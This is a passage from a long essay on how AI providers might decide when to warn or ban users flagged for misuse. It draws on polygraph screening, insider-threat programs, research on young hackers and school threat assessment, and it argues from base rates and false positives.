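The two costs vary by penalty, so each penalty has its own threshold. In the table, which again uses invented numbers, C_fn is the harm the penalty would have prevented. It is lower for a warning because many fraudsters would ignore one.

| Penalty | Cost of penalizing a harmless user (C_fp) | Cost of not penalizing a malicious user (C_fn) | Penalize when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
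| Warning | 1 | 20 | About 5% |
| Ban | 200 | 100 | About 67% |

After one flag, the user from the earlier example has an 8% chance of being malicious, which justifies a warning but is far too low for a ban. A second check that repeats the first one's mistakes raises the probability to 14%, which still justifies only a warning. If the second check is independent of the first, the probability rises to 89%, which is high enough to support a ban.

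When the possible harm is enormous, the rule can justify banning many harmless people. If failing to ban someone who wants to build a biological weapon costs 20,000 units, the threshold for a ban falls to about 1%, and the provider could end up banning 99 harmless biologists for every dangerous one. However, C_fn should include only the harm that a ban would prevent after the provider has used milder measures. If blocking the dangerous answers already removes 99.5% of the expected harm, a ban can prevent only the remaining 100 units, and the threshold returns to 67%. A provider with weak safeguards therefore has a stronger argument for banning people on weak evidence, even though the safeguards are the provider's fault and harmless biologists suffer the bans.

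### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The US government has had to make this choice about its own staff. A polygraph records bodily responses such as heart rate while a person answers questions, and an examiner uses the record to judge whether the person is lying. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considers whether the Department of Energy should use polygraphs to look for security risks in its laboratories. It calculates the results if 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, took a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The example assumes a more accurate test than the research on polygraphs supported.

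| Setting of the test | Result | Spies | Nonspies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detects about 80% of spies | Fail | 8 | 1,598 | 1,606 |
| | Pass | 2 | 8,392 | 8,394 |
| Greatly reduces false positives | Fail | 2 | 39 | 41 |
| | Pass | 8 | 9,951 | 9,959 |
| Either | Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

With the sensitive setting, the department would have to investigate 1,606 people to find eight spies. With the strict one, it would have to investigate only 41 people, but eight of the ten spies would pass. The strict test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but passing everybody without a test would be correct for 99.9% of them. The committee concluded that the polygraph wasn't accurate enough to justify relying on it for screening employees.

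Vague screening questions add to the problem. A detective investigating a particular crime can ask whether a suspect saw the victim on Monday, but an examiner screening staff has to ask something like "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" An honest employee may wonder whether a careless remark at dinner counts. The committee found no agency with clear and stable criteria for judging the answers. AI providers have a similar difficulty with jailbreaks, as the dispute over Claude Fable 5 showed. It is usually easier to establish that a user attacked a named company on a certain day than that they are the sort of person who might.

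The committee also worried about countermeasures, because a trained spy has more reason than anyone to learn how to beat the test. The detection rates in the table could therefore be too optimistic for the people the department most wanted to catch. Similarly, the classifier in the invented example may catch 90% of malicious users overall while missing most of the skilled ones.

Doctors also use imperfect tests to screen for uncommon diseases, but they can often follow a positive result with a more accurate test. The committee pointed out that there was no more accurate test to follow a failed polygraph. It advised agencies that used polygraph screening at all to treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate in detail, and never as grounds for action against the employee. The same rule seems right for AI classifiers, at least for suspensions and bans.

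Polygraphs might still have some value as a deterrent, since people who believe in the test may confess or decide not to apply. But the committee warned that officials who also believe in the test may neglect other precautions, and that agencies may lose skilled staff to false suspicion. The Energy Department later narrowed its program from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. Testing fewer people reduces the number of false positives and concentrates the effort on the positions where a spy could do the most damage, though it doesn't make the test more accurate.

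### Careless, curious and malicious staff

Modern insider-threat programs look for more than spies. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), divides insider threats into unintentional and intentional ones. Unintentional threats include accidents, such as emailing a document to the wrong address, and negligence, such as letting a stranger follow an employee through a secure door. An intentional or "malicious" insider acts to harm the organization for personal benefit or because of a grievance.

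The agency has no category for someone who is merely curious. An employee who guesses a colleague's password to see whether it works has broken a rule on purpose, so the act is hardly an accident, but they may not want to hurt anyone. Negligence is probably the nearest fit, because the agency uses the word for people who know the security rules and choose to ignore them. Since May 2023, Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) has avoided some of this difficulty by defining an insider threat as someone who either intends to cause harm or is likely to, which could include a reckless experimenter. This definition is sensible for deciding whom to stop but doesn't help an employer assign blame.

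A program can still separate the three groups by asking whether the person knew the rule, whether they meant to break it, and whether they meant to cause harm or stood to gain. A careless employee may not have known the rule, or may have stopped paying attention to it. A curious one meant to break it, and a malicious one also wanted the damage or the profit. The first two questions are usually easier to answer because training records and system logs bear on them directly. To answer the third, an investigator generally needs to know something about the person's life that the logs don't show, such as a debt, a quarrel or a job offer from a competitor.

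Carelessness seems to be the most common cause of insider incidents. In the Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026), negligent employees caused 53% of incidents, malicious insiders 27%, and outsiders using stolen logins 20%. The institute interviewed 8,750 security and IT staff at 354 organizations and analyzed 7,490 incidents. DTEX, which sells security products, sponsored the research. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cost of Insider Incidents Surges 20% to Nearly $20m* presents the same percentages as shares of the money lost, but the institute's summary describes them as shares of incidents.

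The true base rate of malice among staff is certainly far lower than 27%, and these figures don't mean that 27% of suspicious employees are malicious. The sample of 354 organizations includes only those that had suffered at least one serious incident. The study also counts an event only if it damaged the organization's data, networks or systems, so it leaves out curious employees who look around without changing anything and the thousands of people who set off false alarms.

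### The path from a troubled employee to an attack

Some researchers have tried to identify dangerous insiders before they act. Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (2015), reviewed past cases of espionage, sabotage and workplace violence and described four elements that tended to build up over time, in roughly this order:

| Element | Examples |
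|---|---|
| Personal predispositions | Psychiatric or alcohol problems, earlier rule-breaking, ties to hostile groups |
| Stressors | A bereavement, debt, a bad performance review |
| Concerning behaviors | Security violations, arguments with colleagues, unreported foreign travel |
| Problematic responses by the organization | Ignoring the behavior, investigating badly, dismissing the person abruptly |

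Very few employees display all four elements, and even those who do may never attack, because good management or a change in their lives can prevent it. Shaw and Sellers also found that many attackers had shown warning signs beforehand. In one study they cite, 80% of offenders had already come to their employer's attention for concerning behavior, such as lateness, arguments or security violations. In research on attacks in the financial sector, other people knew something specific about the insider's plans in 31% of cases.

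The 80% figure doesn't show that employers should watch for lateness and arguments, because it is the share of offenders who had behaved badly, and the share of badly behaved employees who become offenders can be far smaller. In a company of 10,000 people with ten future attackers, eight of the ten might show concerning behavior. If one in ten loyal employees also arrived late or quarreled with a colleague, 999 of them would match the description too, and fewer than 1% of the people on the list would be attackers. Attackers would be only eight times as likely as loyal employees to match the description, which is a likelihood ratio of 8 in Bayes' rule.

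The cases are also limited because investigators can study only the insiders they know about. Someone who stole files for twenty years without quarreling with anyone may not be in the data. The paper's claim that normal, well-adjusted people don't commit hostile insider acts therefore looks too confident. Elsewhere Shaw and Sellers are more cautious. They say that the science of judging security risks is still in its infancy and that its ability to predict who will act is not well established. They recommend the model mainly for setting priorities among employees who have already attracted concern.

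Shaw's *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security* describes later versions of the model that add pressures on a whole organization or community, such as redundancies or the COVID-19 pandemic. Shaw also helped turn the model into scoring tools. One takes an analyst about two hours per person, and a shorter one takes about 20 minutes. Scoring the 21,780 flagged users in the invented example with the shorter tool would take about 7,300 hours, or roughly four people working for a year. A large AI company could easily afford that, but it lacks the information to fill in the form, since it rarely knows whether a user has just had a bad performance review.

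An AI provider sometimes knows about a user's personal troubles, because people tell chatbots about their divorces, debts and depression. Using this information to judge users would be a mistake, because such troubles are so common that they would add very little to the odds of malice. Users who learned that a provider treated their troubles as warning signs would also have good reason to stop confiding in it. Concerning behaviors carry over from insider-threat programs to AI services better than predispositions or stressors do, because they are at least things the user did on the service.

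The last element of the model is probably the most useful for providers, since it concerns their own conduct. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer who lost the job for secretly monitoring executives' communications and hacked the company several years later. The former officer blamed the abrupt and humiliating way security staff had handled the matter. The paper also cites research that found dismissed employees had carried out more than 80% of sabotage incidents against critical infrastructure information systems. This suggests that removing someone doesn't always end the risk, though it doesn't prove that dismissal caused the sabotage, because employers may dismiss the angriest people first. An AI user who loses an account can usually find another model within minutes.

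### Investigating before deciding

Current government guidance is meant to keep an alarm from leading directly to punishment. CISA's *Assessing Insider Threats* advises organizations to judge behavior rather than profiles, and to have this done by a team that includes security staff, human resources, lawyers and, where necessary, mental health professionals. The team first screens each reported concern. If the concern is unfounded, a manager follows up with the employee as usual. If it seems serious, the team fully assesses the risk before recommending what to do. If somebody is in immediate danger, the team skips the assessment and calls security or the police.

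The agency describes the whole process as respectful and focused on helping the person of concern. It also warns teams not to rely too heavily on their tools. Automated analysis can find a threat sooner, but an experienced investigator still has to check the data and understand the context. The agency says scoring models work best after a team has identified someone and knows that they are moving towards a malicious act. This advice is statistically sound as well as considerate, because threats are much more common among people who have already given specific cause for concern than among the staff as a whole.

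A mixed team also comes closer to the independent second check that a provider needs. The security department may see only that an employee copied 4,000 files late at night. Human resources may know that the employee is changing departments next week, and the manager may have asked for the copies. This information was not in the log that raised the alarm, so it can reveal a false alarm that rereading the log could not.

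The US government has continued to promote this approach in 2026. In January, CISA published separate advice on assembling such a team, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases New Guidance on Assembling Multi-Disciplinary Insider Threat Management Teams*. Its main guide, updated in September, recommends that privacy staff take part too, according to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026). The guide also covers what to do when an employee leaves involuntarily, including removing their access according to the risk they pose.

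Some employers are required to have an insider-threat program. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's *Industrial Security Letter* (2026) reminds contractors with access to classified information that they must appoint a senior official to run the program, collect and combine signs of insider threats, and train employees before they see classified information and every year afterwards. Those employees must also report adverse information that could affect a colleague's clearance. AI providers have no equivalent source of reports. The people around a fraudster don't know which account the fraudster uses, and would have no duty to tell the provider if they did.

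### Giving people a reason to cooperate

Researchers at CERT, a cybersecurity division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, argue that employers can also reduce the number of insiders who turn hostile. *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence* describes positive deterrence as treating people in ways that make them want to protect the organization, such as paying them fairly, giving honest feedback and helping them through personal difficulties. It is meant to work alongside "command and control", which means rules, monitoring and punishment. The researchers think control alone eventually undermines goodwill, partly because people resent limits on their freedom and privacy.

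Their evidence is encouraging but limited. In a survey CERT began in 2015 among organizations that share information about insider threats, those whose staff felt better supported had less insider misbehavior. The support could have reduced the misbehavior, but frequent theft might also make an organization more suspicious and less pleasant to work for. In a follow-up survey, people who run insider-threat programs worried that too much control could infringe employees' rights, reduce productivity, damage trust and drive away valued staff.

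AI providers can't offer their users fair pay or a kind supervisor, so most of positive deterrence doesn't transfer. But they could adopt two of CERT's suggestions by combining penalties with a confidential way to complain about them, and by making investigators look for evidence against their suspicion as well as for it. In the researcher's case, an investigator would have to check for a published study or an earlier report to the company before treating hundreds of refusals as an attack. That check would take a few minutes and could easily change the decision.

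### What employers have that AI providers lack

An employer usually knows who its employees are, what they are working on and what a normal week looks like for them. If a chemist starts downloading payroll files, the mismatch is obvious. An AI provider often has only an email address and can't tell whether a question about payroll software comes from a chemist or an accountant. An employer can also ask an employee for an explanation and check it with their manager. A provider usually can't check a fraudster's story this way. Even with these advantages, the organizations in the Ponemon Institute's study took an average of 67 days to contain an incident and contained only 13% within 30 days.

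The difference in scale is just as important. The sensitive polygraph setting would give the laboratories a long list of suspects, but investigators could eventually work through it. A service with 300 million users that wrongly flagged 0.1% of them would have 300,000 harmless people to investigate.

Employers also have a stronger incentive to avoid both kinds of error. A laboratory bears the loss itself whether it dismisses a loyal physicist or keeps a spy who takes its secrets. An AI provider that bans a harmless user loses perhaps a monthly subscription, while the user may lose a project or a job. When the provider misses an attacker, most of the harm falls on strangers. A provider that put only its own losses into the threshold formula could therefore set the threshold much too high or too low. It should include the losses to users and victims as well, although the formula doesn't require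 this.

Providers have a big advantage over employers because they can often block dangerous answers while they wait for better evidence about a user. An employee with a key to the filing cabinet can take everything in a single evening. When a flagged account belongs to a company's workplace plan, the provider could also ask the company's security team whether the employee is doing authorized work, which the team may be able to find out with one phone call. The provider would need to be careful, because a false alarm could reveal an employee's private questions to their boss.

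For everyone else, the most promising idea to borrow may be the Energy Department's decision to concentrate on fewer people. If the provider ran its closest checks only on 20,000 users who ask for the riskiest kinds of biology help, with the same base rate and classifier as before, it would flag 18 malicious users and about 200 harmless ones. The precision would still be only 8%, but a small team could investigate 218 people one at a time, write to them, and look up where they work. If the provider blocked the dangerous answers in the meantime, none of the harmless users would have to lose an account while the team investigates.

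## Does curiosity turn into harm? Evidence from schools and young hackers

A provider that blocks a dangerous answer doesn't have to decide immediately what to do about the user, but it still has to guess what a curious user will do next. If most teenagers who try a jailbreak for fun later use one to hurt somebody, an early penalty might be justified despite the false positives. If hardly any do, the penalty falls mainly on people who would have stopped anyway. Schools and police have years of experience with a similar problem, since some students break into computers or threaten violence, and most of them never do anything worse.

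### Students with a teacher's password

Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, analyzed 215 reports of insider data breaches at schools and colleges between January 2022 and August 2024. Students caused 57% of the incidents, according to its *Insider threat of students leading to increasing number of cyber attacks* (2025). Stolen login details accounted for 30% of the incidents, and students were responsible for 97% of those, or about 63. Many had guessed a weak password or found one on a piece of paper. Only 5% of all the incidents involved sophisticated techniques to bypass security.

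"Insider attack" is too strong a label for some of the 215 incidents the regulator describes that way. In 20% of cases staff had sent data to their own devices, and in 17% somebody had set up a system or its access rights incorrectly. Another 23% came from poor practices such as leaving a device unattended or letting students use a staff device.

The ICO describes two cases in which students got into an information system. In the first, three Year 11 students (usually aged 15 or 16) entered a secondary school's system that held personal information on more than 1,400 students. They used tools from the internet to break passwords and security protocols. They said they were interested in IT and cybersecurity and wanted to test their skills, and two admitted belonging to a hackers' forum. In the second, a college student used a staff login to view, change or delete information about more than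 9,000 people in a system that held health data and notes on students' welfare. The college told the police. The ICO does not give the student's motive.

The regulator also lists dares, notoriety, money, revenge and rivalries as reasons why children hack. Schools Week's *Pupils behind more than half of 'insider' school cyber attacks* (2025) attributes this list to the National Crime Agency (NCA), which leads Britain's work against serious and organized crime. The list therefore doesn't show how many of the students in the 215 reports acted on a dare or for any of the other reasons.

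Breach reports also can't show how many students probe a system and stop. A student who tries three passwords and gives up hasn't caused a breach, and one who gets in, looks around and logs out may escape notice. The reports end with the incident, so they don't record whether the three Year 11 students later attacked anyone else or took jobs in security.

### From a dare to a crime

Heather Toomey, the ICO's principal cyber specialist, warned that what begins as "a dare, a challenge, a bit of fun" can lead to damaging attacks on organizations or critical infrastructure. This surely happens with some people, but a provider deciding what to do about the 15-year-old with the television jailbreak needs to know how often curious people go on to offend. That can't be inferred just from the share of offenders who started out curious, even if that share is high.

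Some of the best-known British research supports only the first claim. The National Crime Agency's *Pathways Into Cyber Crime* (2017) drew on intelligence, academic studies and interviews with offenders. BBC News' *Free hacking tools 'help young into cyber-crime'* reported that police had arrested or cautioned the interviewees, and that many had started on websites about cheating in games or modifying them. The agency acknowledged that it had conducted relatively few interviews. A bigger problem is that it didn't interview people who had visited the same websites and never committed a crime.

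Even if most serious cybercriminals started out curious, it could still be rare for a curious child to become one. In an NCA survey, 20% of children aged 10 to 16 had done something that violates the Computer Misuse Act, Britain's main law against hacking. Suppose that 20,000 of 100,000 children do so, mostly out of curiosity, and, using invented numbers from here on, that 100 of the 100,000 later become serious cybercriminals. If 90 of those 100 were among the 20,000, then 90% of the serious offenders started this way, but fewer than 0.5% of the 20,000 became serious offenders.

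The 20% figure covers a wide range of behavior. The agency's examples of low-level offending include trying to get into a protected server, but also buying something with the card details saved on another person's account, which takes no technical skill. Among children who play computer games, the figure was 25%. *Intention to hack*, a 2021 survey of 3,985 people aged 16 to 19 in nine European countries, found that about 16% had hacked and about 2%, or roughly one in eight of those who had hacked, did so often or very often. The survey questioned each person only once, so it can't show how many of the others had stopped for good.

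The National Crime Agency's *Youth Pathways into Cyber Crime in the UK* (2022) comes closer to measuring progression. Of 67 young people in the denial-of-service cases it examined, eight (12%) went on to more serious cyber offenses. With so few people, the true figure could be anywhere from about 6% to 22%, even if the sample was representative. These young people had already attacked somebody's connection or website, so the figure is probably lower for teenagers who have only tested a chatbot's refusals.

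The 2022 assessment concludes that most low-level offenders stop after contact with the police or when they leave a group that encourages hacking. Those who continue often want recognition from other hackers and a sense of belonging. The agency considers it a "realistic possibility" (a 40% to 50% probability on its published scale) that an interest in technology is the main driver of progression. It adds that this interest has to be combined with the right surroundings, such as a group already committing offenses. Many offenders who broke into networks had tested their skills on their own school or had been trying to get around school and parental controls.

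Some young offenders don't know they are breaking the law, although the assessment is inconsistent about how many. It describes most people who pay for denial-of-service attacks during online games as unaware that this is a crime in one passage, but only a minority in another. The difference matters when choosing a first response, because explaining a rule can change the mind of someone who didn't know it but gives no new information to someone who did.

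### What happened to the people police referred

Britain tries to turn young hackers towards legal work instead of only punishing them. The National Crime Agency (NCA) coordinates the *Cyber Choices* program, which police cyber teams deliver. The program explains the Computer Misuse Act and points people to lawful ways of using their skills. A 2026 NCA brochure for ages 12 to 17 treats experimenting with technology as a "great" skill that some people use illegally, often without knowing the law. The program is voluntary, and the Metropolitan Police team can't work with anyone under investigation for a cyber offense until the case is over.

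The National Crime Agency's *Cyber Prevent* (2026) tracks 1,041 people whom police referred to the national scheme between December 2017 and April 2025. By September 2025, six of them (0.58%) had a proven new offense under the Computer Misuse Act, and 144 (13.8%) had a proven new offense of any kind. The rate for offenses of any kind varied with age.

| Age at referral | People | Share with a proven new offense of any kind |
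|---|---|---|
| Under 14 | 262 | 9.9% |
| 14 or 15 | 371 | 19.4% |
| 16 or 17 | 209 | 13.9% |
| 18 to 24 | 143 | 11.9% |
| 25 or over | 56 | 0% |

The agency compares the 0.58% with a figure of 1.14% from *Cyber offending predictors and pathways in middle adolescence* (Maras, Sweiry and colleagues, 2024) for young people who persisted in cyber offending between the ages of 14 and 17. The two figures measure different things, so the comparison does not show that the program halves reoffending, even though it appears to. Maras and colleagues asked a general sample of young people what they had done, whereas the agency counted only offenses on police records. A teenager who reads a friend's messages may admit it in a survey but will hardly ever get a criminal record for it. On the other hand, a group of known offenders should contain more persistent hackers than the general population does.

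The evaluation had no comparison group, and the agency makes no causal claims. Some people had been in the scheme for less than six months when the count ended, and the agency had to assume that police had delivered the planned help to some early referrals. The results still make it unlikely that a large share of these young hackers were soon convicted of serious computer crime. They can't show how many continued without getting caught, or how many would have stopped without any help.

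The strongest predictors of reoffending had little to do with computers. Of the 28 people with an earlier offense of common assault, 57% committed another offense of some kind, compared with 13% of everyone else. Of the 15 people with an earlier fraud offense, 40% reoffended. These groups are very small, but *Intention to hack* also found that deviant behavior offline predicted hacking. The agency thinks people who hack for money may need a different program from those who hack out of curiosity. An AI provider can't see a user's past offenses, so it would have to rely on the probing alone, which is probably a weaker sign.

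For *An evaluation of police interventions for cybercrime prevention*, Bada, Hutchings and colleagues (2023) surveyed people who had attended a workshop or received a police visit or warning letter. They wrote to 182, and 23 completed the survey. Thirteen said they had become involved for fun, 12 because it was an interesting challenge and two for money. The jailbreakers Inie and colleagues interviewed had similar motives. Of the 20 survey respondents who described their behavior afterwards, 14 reported no further offenses. Those who had attended a workshop did no better than those who hadn't, though they valued the career advice.

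Few people replied, and those still offending had good reason not to. The replies are still useful because six people gave reasons for stopping that were unrelated to the police or preceded any contact with them. One wrote "Grew up...", and another had stopped years before the warning arrived. If many young people give up hacking as they get older, almost any response will appear to work, including doing nothing. Bada and colleagues recommend a randomized trial to separate the effect of a response from the effect of getting older.

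### Transient and substantive threats

Threatening a classmate is very different from hacking, but schools that respond to threats must also separate a few dangerous students from many who don't mean what they say. American public schools recorded about 480,000 student threats of physical attack in the 2007–08 school year. Dewey Cornell, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, and colleagues began developing a method for judging such threats in 2001. *Overview of the Comprehensive School Threat Assessment Guidelines (CSTAG)* (Cornell, 2019) explains that the method doesn't use a profile because the FBI and the Secret Service had found that school attackers were often bullied, angry or depressed, but so were many other students. Almost all the attackers had told their peers what they intended, however, so an assessment under Cornell's method starts when a student makes a threat.

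A transient threat, such as "I'm gonna kill you" shouted as a joke or during a game, doesn't reflect a real intention to harm anyone. A substantive threat poses a continuing risk. Signs include planning, recruiting accomplices and getting a weapon, so a student who threatens to stab a classmate and has a knife in their bag has probably made a substantive threat.

A team that usually includes an administrator, a mental health professional and a school police officer follows up to five steps:

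1. The team interviews the student, the intended victim and any witnesses, and writes down the exact words and the circumstances. If nobody communicated an intention to harm, it is not a threat.
2. If the student gives a convincing explanation or apology, the team treats the threat as transient and closes the case, perhaps after offering help. If the team remains unsure, it must treat the threat as substantive.
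3. For a substantive threat, the team protects and warns the intended victim, contacts both sets of parents, tries to settle the conflict and disciplines the student where appropriate. A threat to hit or fight someone counts as serious, and the case ends here.
4. A threat to kill, rape or badly injure someone with a weapon counts as very serious. A professional screens the student for mental health needs, the police look for evidence of preparation, and the team writes a safety plan. The school may suspend the student briefly in the meantime.
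5. The team carries out the plan, stays in contact with the student and changes the plan if it isn't working.

Judging whether a threat is transient or substantive, the second step, is difficult. In a study of 844 cases, raters agreed 70% of the time, with a kappa of 0.53. That is close to the kappa of 0.55 for the university students who judged prompts in Ferrao and colleagues' research, even though the school teams could interview people.

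Threats classified as serious or very serious led to attacks more often than those classified as transient. Kerere, Cornell and colleagues (2026), in *Student attacks following a school threat assessment*, studied 14,126 cases in Florida and found that 1,533 (10.9%) led to an attack, 38 of which involved a serious injury. In a companion study of 2,349 cases in five states, *Violence following a threat assessment* (2026), the figure was 10%. A review by Daviess (2026), in *BTAM*, reports attack rates from the two studies of 7% to 8% for transient threats, 22% to 33% for serious ones and 29% to 30% for very serious ones. Most of these attacks were minor. Of the 234 attempts in the five-state study, 57 were averted and seven caused serious injuries.

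Teams still miss many attacks because transient threats are so common. Education Week (2023) describes an earlier analysis of Florida cases in which teams classed 64% as transient and 18% as no threat. If 1,000 cases followed that pattern, and 7% of transient threats and 32% of substantive ones led to attacks, there would be about 45 attacks from the 640 transient threats and about 58 from the 180 substantive ones. More than four in ten attacks would then come from students whose threats the team had judged not to be serious.

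In 2013, a Colorado student killed another student and himself after a team had assessed him as a low-level risk. According to Daviess, the assessment did not consider all the available information, and the safety plan had too little follow-up. Daviess therefore recommends reassessing even transient threats when new information emerges.

### Fewer suspensions, and the case against zero tolerance

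The best test of Cornell's method is a randomized trial in a single school district. Twenty schools received training immediately, and another 20 waited a year. During that year 201 students made threats, split almost equally between the groups. Cornell and Lovegrove (2012), in *Student Threat Assessment as a Method of Reducing Student Suspensions*, report how the schools responded.

| Response to the student | Trained schools | Waiting schools |
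|---|---|---|
| Counseling | 56% | 25% |
| Meeting with parents | 75% | 55% |
| Long-term suspension | 25% | 49% |
| Transfer to an alternative school | 4% | 20% |

Only seven students in the trial carried out their threats, too few to compare the two groups. The trial is therefore good evidence that schools can exclude far fewer students, but it doesn't show that threat assessment prevents violence. Cornell also helped run the trial, so independent results matter. Daviess cites a 2025 survey of 121 California high schools that found no reduction in suspensions where schools used threat assessment more.

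Threat assessment doesn't always replace punishment. In a Virginia study, 84% of the students assessed returned to their own school, but the National Institute of Justice reports that 43% of cases led to an out-of-school suspension, usually a short one. A disability rights group has argued that some teams now decide guilt and punishment as well as danger, and that this lets schools get around civil rights protections. Cornell told Chalkbeat (2025) that the argument was speculative and that scientific studies hadn't corroborated it.

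The waiting schools in the trial used zero tolerance, which means automatically removing students from school for certain offenses, whatever they intended. The view that AI providers should penalize every deliberate bypass is similar, and both are attractive because they treat everyone equally. Zero tolerance has a poor record in schools. *Exclusionary School Discipline and Delinquent Outcomes*, by Gerlinger, Viano and colleagues, combined 274 results from 40 studies and found that suspension and expulsion predicted more delinquency afterwards.

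Schools don't suspend students at random, so some suspended students might have got into more trouble anyway. Research that compares whole schools is less open to this objection. Andrew Bacher-Hicks and colleagues found that attending a school with a high suspension rate led to worse outcomes later, including more arrests and incarceration. The Harvard Graduate School of Education quotes Bacher-Hicks as saying that the harm extended to all students, which counts against the idea that removing disruptive students benefits the rest. The only sign of a short-term benefit was better test scores for boys who were not from minority groups.

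A 2023 Tennessee law shows how zero tolerance can work in practice. It required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police. ProPublica describes a school that expelled a 10-year-old for a year after classmates said the child had pointed a finger like a gun. A 13-year-old with autism told a teacher that the school would blow up if anyone looked in his backpack. Police arrested him on a felony charge, and he later explained that he had been protecting a stuffed bunny. ProPublica also found that police in Hamilton County arrested children even though school officials had rated most of the incidents "low level". In April 2026, lawmakers passed a bill to fix the law, according to WPLN News' *threats of mass violence* page.

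Supporters of strict rules could reasonably point to the Colorado killing, where people used their discretion and got it wrong. But suspending the student wouldn't necessarily have stopped him, since he could have come back with a weapon, and it could have ended the school's regular contact with him.

### Software that watches students' accounts

Many American schools now use software to scan what students write on school accounts for threats and signs of self-harm. These schools are in a position closer to an AI provider's, because a classifier screens the words before anyone talks to the student. The Associated Press obtained records from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, for *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025). A program called Gaggle had alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in 10 months, and officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues.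 More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework.

The mistakes often came from ignoring context. Gaggle flagged one student for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". It also reported suspected nudity in a photography class's work and deleted the pictures from the students' online storage. The students had to use their own backups to prove the report was wrong. The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alarms.

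About a third of the alerts were worth attention, much better than the 8% precision in the earlier example of a classifier for AI users. But the school officials were looking for any real concern, including students who needed help, not just people who meant harm. The figures also don't include dangerous messages that the software missed. Lawrence officials say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Companies that sell such software rarely publish their false-alarm rates.

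Monitoring can affect a large share of students. In Vancouver, Washington, Gaggle flagged nearly 2,200 students, about 10% of the district, between October 2023 and October 2024, according to Value the Markets' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*. At the district's arts school, it flagged about one in four. One student there had to see the principal over a short story with a mildly violent scene. A district counselor defended even false alarms as a chance to meet students they might not otherwise know.

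That is a fair defense when an alert leads to a friendly conversation, but it doesn't excuse what happened to a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee. Her friends had teased her by calling her Mexican, and when one of them asked about her plans, she replied with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans on Thursday. Gaggle flagged it, and police arrested her that morning. According to her mother, they strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, said he wished the school had treated it as "a teachable moment". The same false alarm can lead to a ten-minute conversation or a night in jail, depending on how adults respond.

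### When a provider can't interview the user

About one in ten school threat cases leads to some kind of attack, close to the 8% of flagged users who were malicious in the invented example. Because of those odds, people using Cornell's method ask questions, most of which would also be useful to an AI provider. A reviewer could look for a named victim, preparation outside the chat, accomplices or a tool that is ready to use.

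The interview is harder to copy, because a provider can't question witnesses or call a teacher who has known the user for years. The NCA found that referrals from schools and local police were better than its own investigations at identifying skilled young hackers, partly because teachers and parents know the young person. A written explanation from the user would still help in some cases. The hobbyist could send a photograph of the television with its settings menu open, and the researcher could send a study plan. The provider shouldn't treat a failure to reply as an admission of guilt, because many people ignore messages from companies, and a teenager may be embarrassed.

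For the same reason, providers shouldn't copy the rule that an unresolved threat counts as substantive. The rule affects few students because a school team can resolve most cases in person, but a provider would leave most of its cases unresolved and so treat thousands of harmless people as suspects. Cornell's third step suggests a better default, because it separates protecting the victim from disciplining the student. The provider can keep blocking the dangerous answer and leave the account open unless new evidence appears. A credible threat to a named person is an exception, because the possible victim may need protection before anyone can establish what the user meant.

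The evidence on young hackers also has limits when applied to AI. None of these studies followed people who jailbreak chatbots, and most of the young people in them had already interfered with somebody else's computer or account, which makes them more worrying than teenagers who test refusals on their own accounts. However, the NCA is almost certain that ready-made tools and instructional videos have made it easier to start committing cybercrime. An AI system that writes and runs the attack could do the same, so a curious teenager may now be able to cause serious damage before losing interest. This risk is a much better reason to have strong safeguards for everyone than to ban the teenager.

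### Extra care with minors

Providers often can't be sure which users are children, but they could use rough signs, such as a stated age or talk of homework, to decide when a person should review a case before any lasting penalty. An adult fraudster might pretend to be 15 to get gentler treatment, but would gain little if the provider blocked the same answers for everyone and was more lenient only in its penalties.

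A first notice to a young user should explain the rule in plain language, without accusing them of a crime, and suggest a legal alternative, such as a hacking competition that provides its own targets. If a parent supervises the account, the provider could involve them, as schools do, but should be careful about what it reveals. A child who has asked a chatbot about sexuality or violence at home could be in danger if a parent reads the conversation.

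Reviewers should also be careful with users who communicate unusually. About 17% of the people British police referred or investigated for cyber offenses between 2017 and 2020 had an autism diagnosis or described themselves as having autistic traits, compared with a diagnosis rate of 1% to 2% in the general population. The NCA says this doesn't establish a link between autism and cybercrime. But a reviewer who treats blunt language or an intense interest in one subject as a sign of malice could easily misjudge some of these young people.

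Reports to the police need particular care, because an officer may see only the alarming sentence. In Florida, Snapchat's automated system detected a teenage girl's joke about school shootings in a private story. The company alerted the FBI, and police arrested her at school within hours. An AI provider that has to report a threat could have a person read the whole conversation first, and send the police enough of it to show whether the user was joking.

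Finally, providers shouldn't keep a child's records for longer than necessary. The 14- and 15-year-olds in the NCA's evaluation had the highest rate of new offenses, but about four in five had none on record. A provider could let a minor's strikes expire after a few months if nothing serious follows. It should also store the flagged conversations securely. Newsday reported that when reporters investigating school monitoring requested records from a district, they accidentally received access to almost 3,500 sensitive student documents. The files had no password, so anyone with the link could read them.

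## Do warnings, limits and bans change what users do?

Few of the young hackers whom British police referred for help were recorded committing another computer offense, but nobody knows how many would have stopped anyway. AI providers have the same problem when they judge whether their penalties work. A user who gets a warning and is never flagged again may have learned the rule, lost interest, moved to another service or become better at hiding. A ban can work without changing the user's mind, but only if it keeps them out.

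### How penalties escalate

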